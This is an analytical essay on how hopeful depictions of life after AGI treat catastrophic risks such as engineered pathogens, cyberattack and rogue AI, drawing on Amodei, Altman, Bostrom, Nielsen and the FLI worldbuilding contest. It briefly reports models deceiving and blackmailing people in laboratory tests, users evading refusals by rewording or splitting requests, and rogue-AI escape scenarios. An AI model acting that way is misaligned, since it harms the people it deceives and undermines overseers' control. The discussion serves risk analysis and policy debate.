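# How optimistic depictions of life after AGI handle catastrophic risks, or leave them out

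## Good futures with AGI and the dangers that would remain in them

A post-AGI depiction is an essay, scenario, contest entry or work of fiction that describes a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. AGI is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at it. Definitions vary slightly. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), defines both by what a system can rapidly learn to do, and excludes games such as noughts and crosses, which people already play almost as well as possible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better" than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under all these definitions, the machines can do the work of a research scientist, and most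 of the hopes and fears about them are based on that ability.

Hopeful depictions of life after AGI come from heads of AI companies, contest entrants, forecasters, philosophers and novelists. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that powerful AI could fit a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years, including cures for most diseases. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held a worldbuilding contest whose entrants invented a hopeful 2045 with AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for once machines had solved their practical problems. Iain M. Banks's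 Culture novels follow a rich interstellar society run by benevolent artificial Minds.

These works have different aims, so it would be unfair to judge them all as forecasts. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to the forum post *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The new scenario describes a cautious decade of work on alignment, but still has only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Detailed hopeful work is scarce. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who convened a workshop on post-AGI civilisation in July 2025, said afterwards that there was "basically no plan or positive vision out there" (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*).

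A good world of this kind would still contain people, states and machines able to cause mass death. Amodei wrote about these dangers in a separate essay in January 2026, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel to the first.

### Four classes of danger

An engineered pathogen is a virus or bacterium altered or designed to do more harm than its natural relatives. Unlike a bomb, it multiplies after release, so a small group could harm people on every continent. The Black Death, a natural disease, killed around half of Europe's population, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. AI can supply expertise that would-be attackers lack. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after their tests could not rule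 out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report adds that it is hard to assess how much the need for materials still holds novices back.

A cyberattack becomes a catastrophic danger when it reaches systems that people's lives depend on, such as electricity, water and the command of nuclear weapons. Much of this equipment runs on old software, and operators may leave known flaws unfixed for years because the plant cannot stop for repairs or the software's maker no longer exists. AI systems already find such flaws. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The *International AI Safety Report* also found that criminal and state-associated groups were using AI in their operations, and in February 2026 it left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

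A rogue AI is a system acting outside the control of any person or institution responsible for it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Companies and armies might hand over decisions little by little until they could no longer take them back, automated AI research might advance faster than its safeguards, or one person might let a capable system loose on purpose. Theft is a related but separate danger, since a stolen AI may obey its new owner perfectly. A thief who copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it. The *International AI Safety Report* judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the capabilities for a lasting escape from human control but were improving in relevant skills, such as working autonomously. Depictions of life after AGI involve far more capable systems by definition, so that judgement does not cover them.

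The last class covers every other technology with comparable reach. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from the mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some scientists think that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that they could spread through the biosphere. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life gave it up and published a warning in *Science*. The class also includes autonomous weapons. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) counts new destructive technologies among the challenges that a burst of AI-driven research would bring, and a summary from Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, gives drone swarms as an example. History suggests that the class should also include inventions nobody has conceived, though these are awkward to write about. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026)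 gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American bomb test of 1954. Its designers, who included some of the best physicists of the day, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would stay inert.

### Why solving alignment does not remove them

Many hopeful depictions assume that someone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, within limits that society accepts. Solving it would remove a large part of the danger from rogue AI but leave much of the other catastrophic risk in place.

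One reason is that an obedient system serves the purposes of whoever commands it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and its leaders came to believe they should bring about the apocalypse themselves. Their sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured over 5,000. The cult wanted to kill millions but lacked the skill. Nielsen argues that a fully obedient superintelligence working for such a group could be as destructive as one that had escaped human control, and that how much power a system confers matters more than whether a human or the machine directs it.

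Developers can reply that a well-aligned system would refuse dangerous requests. Today's commercial models do refuse many of them, though users can sometimes get round a refusal by rewording a request or breaking it into steps. But a refusal protects the world only if every comparable system also refuses. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) identifies this as the central difficulty, because the techniques and knowledge that go into a safe model also help people build one without guardrails, and some people will want to. Armed forces are unlikely to accept a research tool that withholds facts about weapons, and other builders will object on principle to any limit on what a model may say. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made a freely available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. The *International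 AI Safety Report* notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, no one can recall them, and users can run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

Nielsen also argues that an unrestricted system should be easier to build than a restricted one. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a fixed goal, and answers can be checked against nature, whereas what a model ought to refuse depends on social agreement, which changes over time and differs between countries. The argument is persuasive about technical difficulty, but a state might still prevent unrestricted systems by controlling the chips, the laboratories or the builders. Safety would then depend on something other than the alignment of any single model.

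The deepest reason lies in science rather than AI, because a better understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. Nielsen's 2024 essay on wise optimism starts from this observation. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but it also helped make nuclear weapons possible, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann made the same point in 1955, writing that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. If superintelligence sped up discovery in every field, as it would be expected to, it would bring forward dangerous findings along with cures.

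Nielsen worries most about the discovery of a "recipe for ruin", a simple and inexpensive procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Whether a discovery counts as one depends partly on circumstances. A disease that devastates one population may be harmless to another that has immunity, and a missile is less of a threat if a working shield already exists. Some recipes might be "dominant", so hard to defend against that the only protection would be never to develop the technology behind them. The idea that such recipes may be waiting to be found is close to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

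Nielsen presents the likelihood of such recipes as a premise and concedes that it rests largely on intuition. Physicists and chemists tend to find it more natural than economists do. The claim is hard to prove or refute because the cases that matter most are those only a superintelligence could discover, which no human author can describe in detail. History gives doubters some support, since individuals have gained enormous technical power over the past four centuries while violence between people has, on the whole, declined. Nielsen accepts this and credits the institutions and shared norms that provided safety. The worry is that these adapt only as fast as politics allows, while discovery may soon move much faster.

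Sceptics also object that a great deal of extra intelligence would speed up science less than enthusiasts expect, because science depends on slow experiments. They may be right, but the same bottlenecks would delay cures, so an author who promises a century of medical progress in a decade has to assume the same fast schedule for the dangers.

In *Which Future?* Nielsen compares aligning an AI system to making matches safe. Instead of changing the match, societies adopted fire codes, better materials, alarms and fire brigades, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. On this view, rogue AI is one case of a broader problem, which is that too much destructive power is too hard to defend against. The comparison probably understates the value of alignment, since an AI system, unlike a match, can refuse a request or help build the defences. Still,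 it is right to put the burden on society's defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse survey a wider range of problems and reach a similar conclusion. They argue that preparing for AGI means more than ensuring that AI systems are aligned, and that people cannot always leave the remaining challenges for future AI to solve.

### How dangerous capabilities spread

The number of people who could misuse a capability depends on what it costs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of how that cost changes. A developer who spends an amount of money *i* on computing power for training gets performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ is the number of operations the hardware provides for that money and *f*ₐ is the performance the training algorithm achieves with those operations. Both functions rise over time as chips and algorithms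 improve. The spending needed for a given performance therefore falls, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The performance achievable on a given budget also rises, which they call the performance effect.

Their figures come from image recognition and are now dated, but they show how fast training costs can fall. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed about every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost about every six and a half months, which fits the observed fall. At that rate, the cost of a $1 billion training run would fall to about $1 million after ten halvings, which would take about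 five and a half years. This calculation is only an illustration, because large general-purpose models may follow a different curve.

Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. A few very large investors reach that level first. Well-funded companies that are not trying to lead the field follow, and eventually a small group or a single person can afford it. By then the leaders have better models, because the improvements that made the capability affordable also increased what a large budget could buy. Pilz and colleagues see the interval as an opportunity for the leaders to test for the danger, warn governments and use their stronger models to build protection before weaker models with the dangerous capability spread.

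How much the interval helps depends on the danger. A leading model may find and help to repair a software flaw before a weaker one can exploit it. A lead may help much less in biology, because even a very capable system might fail to find a cure for a biological agent that a somewhat weaker one had designed. The lead can also shrink if followers catch up on a task where performance above a certain level brings no further benefit. All of this assumes that everyone trains their own models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief takes them, the recipient gets the model without paying to train it.

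### Five answers

Depictions of life after AGI deal with these dangers in five main ways, often in combination. Some leave them out, and describe a flourishing world without explaining why nobody has destroyed it. Some rely on surveillance, so that the authorities notice a dangerous project early enough to stop it. Others restrict access to the most dangerous knowledge, materials or AI models, keeping them out of most people's hands. Some describe a more open world, protected by vaccines, secure software and other defences good enough that attacks fail or do little harm. Others rely on guardians, which are AI systems with the power to prevent dangerous acts by people, states or other AIs.

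## How optimistic depictions leave the dangers out

Leaving the dangers out is the easiest of the five answers to write, and authors do it in several ways. Some begin with a rule that no catastrophe has happened. Others choose a subject, such as medicine or the meaning of life, that lets them assume someone else has dealt with the threats. A few mention risk in a sentence or two and move on. The omission is often deliberate, and some authors give good reasons for it.

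### A contest that ruled out catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* drew 144 teams from 44 countries. Each team had to describe a world in 2045 where AGI had existed for at least five years and the United States, the European Union and China had kept up a steady if uneasy balance of power. The rules also required that there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes. In the institute's interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, one of the organisers, said this meant that no "COVID 20" had killed half of humanity and no nuclear war had broken out. Entrants therefore could not describe a pandemic attack on that scale, and did not have to explain why none had succeeded.

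The Future of Life Institute explained in a note added to its announcement that the rules were meant to make entrants work out how the world might avoid wars and catastrophes as AGI arrived. Aguirre likewise saw a tension between such a powerful technology and such a familiar world, and left entrants to resolve it.

The prompts strongly influenced which dangers the teams discussed. Each team answered 14 prompts, nearly all in fewer than 250 words. The first mentioned the risks of very powerful AI, and teams had to explain how their world had kept AGI "safe and controlled, at least so far". In others, they had to say whether one AI system was much stronger than the rest, how the world had avoided arms races, and how countries governed new technologies. No prompt mentioned engineered pathogens or cyberattack, so a team could complete the form without thinking about either, although it could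 raise them under arms races or governance.

Mako Yass, who won first prize with "To Light", discusses a 2045 with a pill that ends most human disease, a form of mind uploading and an almost equal division of wealth in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast series. The main danger on the way is rogue AI. Researchers learn to read an AI system's predictions without the system detecting it. They might discover, for example, that it predicts human extinction within 50 years of its release. Yass hopes the shock of such a finding would lead to a worldwide alliance that would build a safe AGI under tight security.

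Disease does appear as a weapon, but it is an AI that would use it. Yass thinks a hostile superintelligence would not need a robot army, because people can catch diseases and their main defence is to retreat into sealed bunkers. Once the alliance has succeeded, the biggest remaining problem is that some people refuse the pill. Yass considered human attackers after submitting the entry. He wondered whether, if weapons ever allowed a tiny faction to exterminate everyone else, society would have to reserve the right to take power away from people who wanted to use them. Such a right would be a large addition to the entry's world, where people can become whatever they wish.

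Seven Cambridge researchers, most of them from a centre that studies existential risk, won joint second prize for "Core Central". The centre's summary, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (CSER, 2022), calls this world "Meraki". In it, a single AI system, run from a supercomputer under Antarctica, directs a hierarchy of regional and specialised "cores" that help run nearly every society. The team gave a lot of thought to rogue AI. After early scares over runaway systems, researchers find ways to analyse what an AI intends to do before it acts, and a United Nations agency employs both people and AIs to keep the cores under control. In the Future of Life Institute's interview with two team members, John Burden says the central system would probably treat a rogue core as a kind of cancer and remove it.

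Burden also names nuclear war and climate change as threats that a centralised system could help to manage, but does not mention engineered pathogens or cyberattack as dangers in the imagined world. The system might be able to detect them, since it gathers huge amounts of data about the population. But Burden presents the data as a basis for fairer decisions, and assumes that people can probably opt out of the collection, which an attacker could presumably do too. Basic AI tools also stay available to the public, with "maybe" some limits on misuse, and a few dissenters campaign for local AI systems independent of the central one.

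"Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, deals with rogue AI by quarantining it. Michael Vassar, its main author, told the Future of Life Institute that the world would end almost immediately if its only AGI were allowed more than the tiniest influence. The AGI's keepers therefore let it produce music and a few books on approved topics, and they monitor even the people who have listened to the music. Vassar calls this world very unstable and says it will need a more permanent solution sooner or later.

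Less general AI systems, meanwhile, have spread everywhere. When the interviewer asked about oddities such as elephants domesticated by gene editing, Vassar replied that a few college students could produce some of them with the AI he expects well before 2045. In a world where students have tools like that, there should be some reason why none of them has started a pandemic, but the contest's rules did not require Vassar to give one.

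Jackson Wagner, who also won a second prize, came closest to covering the other dangers. In *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, Wagner (2022) imagines a crisis in 2038 in which American and Chinese military AI systems react to each other and bring the two countries close to war. Governments respond with a treaty, the Delhi Accords. They merge the leading AI laboratories, nationalise chip factories and supercomputers, ban dangerous research and keep the code of advanced systems secure. Companies and individuals can use weaker systems, but only through controlled access. Although Wagner's answer is under 250 words, it includes a provision to secure "nuclear command systems and viral synthesis technology" against attack. It does not explain how anyone would secure virus synthesis or list power grids and water supplies among the systems to protect.

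All four winners describe an institution or technique for controlling AGI, as the first prompt asked, but they say much less about people who misuse an AI that works as intended. General optimism among the entrants probably doesn't explain this. In a comment on the Future of Life Institute's announcement, written after he became a finalist, Wagner said he was surprised at how gloomy many of the entries were, though most of the gloom concerned large corporations and the climate. He also warned readers not to take his own entry as evidence that alignment would work itself out.

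### Choosing another subject

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes about AI's benefits and leaves out most of the dangers, a choice he explains at the start. He usually concentrates on risks because he thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits, whereas the outcome of the risks depends much more on what people do. He had also avoided writing about the benefits for fear of sounding like a propagandist or a prophet. He wrote the essay because he thought people needed something to fight for, and that fear alone would not motivate them enough. Its five subjects are physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning.

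In the section on health, Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, but this prediction does not extend to engineered pathogens. Much of the same medicine would help against them, but someone designing a weapon could choose features that existing vaccines and drugs do not cover. Amodei does take threats from hostile states seriously. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will automatically favour democracy and peace, so he proposes that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI, partly by controlling the supply of chips, and share the benefits with countries that join. He offers no comparable plan for a small group that has a laboratory and a capable model.

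Bostrom assumes much more in *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World*. In his "solved world", people have developed superintelligence safely, governed it well and made good use of the wealth and technology it brings. This lets him ask what they would live for, whereas his earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) was about how the development of AI might go wrong.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what would give people purpose in a solved world, so he has to assume that the dangers to civilisation have been dealt with. If people still had to protect civilisation from destruction, and their efforts made a difference, they would have an obvious purpose and much of his puzzle would disappear. Bostrom is aware of the danger, since he also proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis. But because the book assumes a solved world, it is not evidence that one is achievable or that it would stay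 solved.

### Altman's brief mention

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI head Sam Altman argues that the take-off towards superintelligence has already begun and that daily life will keep feeling fairly normal as it proceeds. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, along with most of what people want.

Altman discusses risk in only a few sentences. He writes that there are serious safety issues to confront, both technical and social. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, and warns that a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. He suggests that developers first solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company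 or country. Altman accepts that some things will go badly wrong, but trusts society to learn and adapt quickly. He wants users to have a lot of freedom within broad limits that society will have to set.

Altman does not discuss pathogens, cyberattack or stolen models, though his second step would affect all of them. It would hasten the spread of capabilities that Pilz and colleagues described, and would do so for the most powerful technology anyone has built. Altman has a reason for this step, since a superintelligence controlled by one company or government could support a tyranny. But almost everything then depends on the "broad limits", which he does not describe. His trust in adaptation is reasonable for mistakes that unfold slowly, but less so for a pandemic that could kill millions before anyone had adapted.

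### Whether authors may leave the dangers out

Authors who leave out the dangers can argue that they are free to choose the premises of a thought experiment. Economists model markets without fraud, and nobody thinks they believe fraud doesn't exist. A depiction that tried to address every threat would also have little room for anything else.

Hopeful pictures may also be useful in themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's interview, Aguirre compares society to a parent, who has to imagine the accidents that could happen to a child but would be a poor parent if they imagined nothing else. He argues that people need some idea of a good future to know what to start building now. His colleague Anna Yelizarova adds that hopeful futures are harder to imagine than disasters, because a detailed one needs answers to today's most pressing problems. This is a good argument for the contest, but it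 also counts against any entry that does not attempt those answers.

Part of the case for hopeful depictions is psychological. Lara Mani, a member of the "Core Central" team who studies how to communicate catastrophic risk, told the Future of Life Institute that hope can counteract fear and make people more willing to act. Some of her colleagues had never tried to think optimistically about the future before, and they held back for much of the process. Mani wants authors to present hope and risk together, so her argument doesn't support leaving the dangers out.

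The most useful criticism came from a commenter on the Future of Life Institute's announcement, who asked readers to imagine a similar contest in January 2020, in which people tried to prepare for COVID-19 by writing stories where very few died. The writers would have made the virus less infectious, the masks more effective and the public more obedient. A government that planned from those stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to do serious economic damage but too weak to control the disease. The commenter concluded that an author may assume people succeed at something very difficult, because readers can still aim for it, but should not assume that facts nobody controls will be convenient. One of the organisers agreed that good outcomes were more interesting when they came from people's choices than from luck.

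That distinction works well for catastrophic risks. People could try to achieve a treaty on virus synthesis, however unlikely it seems, but they have no control over whether a pathogen is possible that is cheap to make and that no vaccine can stop in time. An author who never mentions such a pathogen has in effect assumed that it is impossible, and readers can't tell how much of the happy ending depends on that assumption.

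Adding the missing protections might also change the world that readers found attractive. Suppose that in one depiction anyone can use any AI model, set up a biology laboratory at home and keep their affairs private. If the only protection needed is a check on orders for synthetic DNA, most people will hardly notice the difference. But if someone has to watch every laboratory and every large computer, people will lose their privacy and perhaps their home laboratories. Wagner's world gives some idea of the restrictions involved. It is set in the same year as "To Light" and has the same peace and AGI, but it also has state-owned chip factories, forbidden research and a cap on the pace of economic growth. The AI Futures Project likewise makes restriction part of the plot in *AI 2040*.

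How much an omission matters depends on what the author wants to conclude. Leaving out the dangers does little damage to Bostrom's question about purpose, although people living under constant supervision might answer it differently. It does more damage to Amodei's medical forecasts, because a cautious government would want to restrict the tools that would compress a century of biology into a decade, and restrictions could slow the cures. Altman's case suffers most because he recommends a policy, wide access to superintelligence. Unless abundance removed every attacker's motive, that policy could be a very bad idea in a world without strong defences, and he does not describe any.

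### Amodei returns to the dangers

Amodei has since written about much of what he left out. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he describes *Machines of Loving Grace* as a picture of a civilisation that has already dealt with the risks and come through the dangerous period. The new essay is about getting through that period. He keeps the first essay's central image of powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but now considers it as a national security adviser might. He asks what other countries should worry about if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appeared somewhere in the world.

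One danger Amodei describes is misuse by individuals and small groups. He argues that motive and ability have seldom gone together. People who want to kill at random usually lack the skill and discipline to make a biological weapon, and people with the skill usually have careers and a great deal to lose. An AI that can patiently guide an amateur through each stage could give the first group the abilities of the second. Biology worries him most because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment all take organisation. He worries less about cyberattacks because he expects them to kill fewer people and thinks defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them.

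Amodei wants developers to train their models to refuse help with biological weapons, and to add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, which gives every company a reason to drop them and undercut its competitors, so Amodei does not want to rely on companies to keep them voluntarily. He favours laws that first require companies to disclose their safety practices and become stricter as evidence of danger accumulates, along with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genes. He also supports work on early detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air, better protective equipment and faster vaccines, but he expects prevention to remain the main defence for now.

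On rogue AI, Amodei rejects both the view that AI systems will inevitably seek power and the view that they will simply do as they are told. He notes that models, including Anthropic's own, have already deceived and blackmailed people in laboratory tests. He proposes training models on a written account of the character and values they should have, studying their internal workings for signs of hidden aims, monitoring them in use, and publishing what goes wrong. He wants legislation here too, because one company's precautions cannot protect the world from AI built by careless companies.

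These safeguards would leave most of the world described in *Machines of Loving Grace* recognisable. People would still get their cures, though a model might sometimes refuse a biologist's legitimate question. But many of the safeguards rely on developers keeping control of their models and obeying the law, so they do little about models that are stolen or openly published. Amodei is writing about how to survive the next few years, and he does not explain what would protect civilisation after that, once such models are cheap.

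In January he also thought that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. By November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wanted laws that would require outside testing, let governments block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

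## The vulnerable world hypothesis as a test for a depicted future

Amodei's safeguards deal with dangers he can already name, above all AI help with biological weapons. An author who wants a good world to last also has to allow for dangers nobody has thought of yet. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom set out the main ways a new technology could devastate civilisation and asked what would protect people from each. The philosopher Bertrand Russell expressed an early form of this worry in a speech to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to the *vulnerable world hypothesis* reference page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

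### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since people can't un-invent things. White balls are beneficial ideas, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls. They haven't drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than wise policy.

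In his main illustration, Bostrom imagines that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough to make a nuclear bomb. He starts from a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In reality, physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce.

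In this story, which Bostrom calls "easy nukes", Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he and Albert Einstein convince the American government to ban nuclear physics, some of the physicists who lose their jobs will guess the reason, and scientists abroad will make the same discovery independently. The government could confiscate glass and batteries instead, but people would hide some. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, the survivors give up glass and electricity, and the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb.

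Nuclear weapons are rare because fissile material is hard to obtain. The energy they release is not what makes them expensive. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the electricity equivalent of a kilotonne of explosive power would cost around $50,000. The difficulty of obtaining fissile material is a fact about nature that could have been different, and in 1933 Szilard had no way of knowing whether nuclear weapons would be easy to make.

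### What the hypothesis claims

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
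- **Limited global governance.** Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. World output fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a danger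 would justify drastic changes in government. He suggests that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed. A period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable, and a society can survive the period by changing how it governs itself.

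The rival view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. Many positions lie between the two, and in *Which Future?* Nielsen suggests asking how vulnerable the world is instead of whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous suffering but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, by spending a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen argues that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups for much less money. Asking how vulnerable the world is helps in reading a hopeful depiction, because its author can say how dangerous the available technology is without settling which dangerous technologies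 remain to be discovered.

### Four types of vulnerability

In a type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilisation with it. A technology can be harder to use and still qualify if each attack does more damage. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after one release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years without much stronger policing.

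A type-2a vulnerability comes from the incentives of powerful actors, usually states. During the Cold War, each superpower could count on its missile submarines to retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither gained much by striking first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whoever attacked first would survive mostly intact, and mutual fear could start a war neither side wanted.

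In Type 2b, a great many people each do a little harm. Bostrom's example is a planet whose climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than Earth's, where people who don't want to hurt anyone cause 15 or 20°C of warming through ordinary driving and farming.

Type 0 is an accident caused by a hidden danger. For example, a physics experiment might start a process that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter, although physicists consider the chance negligible. Bostrom counts an accident as type 0 only if well-coordinated people would also have gone ahead, believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. Before the first nuclear test, American scientists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. If they had found a 1% chance and carried on because they feared a German bomb, rivalry would have been partly to blame and the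 case would look more like type 2a. The two types need different protection, because a treaty that restrains rivals would not correct a mistake that all the experts share.

### What could stabilise a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four routes to safety: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

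Bostrom has little hope that restricting technological development can be a general solution. He considers halting all invention hardly realistic, and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He thinks it makes more sense to give up a few especially dangerous lines of research and to develop protective technologies before the threats they counter.

Changing motives could help most where only a few actors matter. If two nuclear powers were on terms as good as Finland and Sweden's, they would have much less to fear from a technology that favoured striking first. Changing motives looks less promising when everyone is tempted to act harmfully. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it a small part of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half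 of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2%, this would avert disaster only if the saving fell between the old threshold and the new one.

The remaining options are stronger policing and global governance. Strong policing can stop a lone attacker, and Bostrom illustrates an extreme version with his "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones. Policing does not stop a government from starting a war, but global governance could, and it could also deal with countries that refused to police their own citizens. A pathogen that one person could use to kill billions would require both, because a single country with weak policing would endanger everybody else. Bostrom says he has not weighed these powers against all their drawbacks.

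He also doubts that governments could wait for a clear warning. International agreements often take decades, and a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. But a laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction the next week. In the worst case, governments would have hours or days to react.

### The arithmetic of a few attackers

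Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. At exactly one in a million, a population of eight billion would include 8,000 such people. If each of them destroyed a city, civilisation would not survive, even if everyone else had done nothing wrong.

The total also depends on how many people can use the tool and how many attempts fail. If only 100,000 specialists can use it, a rate of one in a million gives an expected 0.1 attackers, so there would probably be none. If all 8 billion people can use it, the same rate gives 8,000 attackers. Even if police stopped 99% of those attacks, 80 cities would be lost.

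A single success is too many when one release of the pathogen could kill billions. If the 8,000 attempts succeed or fail independently, keeping the chance of any success below 1% means letting through no more than about one attempt in 800,000, a record no police force has against any crime.

The one-in-a-million rate is a guess. Many people who would like to destroy a city might never try, or might fail through incompetence. If the true rate were a hundred times lower, there would still be 80 attackers. Civilisation could probably survive the loss of 80 cities, but not 80 competent attempts to start a pandemic of that kind.

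### Questions to ask of a depicted world

A reader can turn Bostrom's analysis into a short list of questions for any story or plan about life after AGI:

1. Who can reach the dangerous capability?
2. What stops the worst-motivated person among them?
3. What stops a state, or millions of ordinary people, when doing harm would benefit them?
4. What catches an accident that nobody foresaw?
5. Does the protection arrive before the threat?

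In a hypothetical novel set in 2070, eight billion people live comfortably, and every home has a machine that makes medicines, including engineered viruses that repair damaged cells. An AI doctor designs each treatment and refuses to make anything harmful. All countries have signed a treaty against biological weapons, and the hospitals are nearly empty.

Almost everyone in this world has access to the dangerous capability, since a machine that makes helpful viruses could presumably make harmful ones. Only the AI doctor's refusal stops the owners with the worst motives. If one in a hundred of the 8,000 potential attackers gets around it, perhaps with a copied model that lacks such limits, 80 people can start a pandemic. The treaty might restrain states, but the novelist mentions no inspectors, so a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

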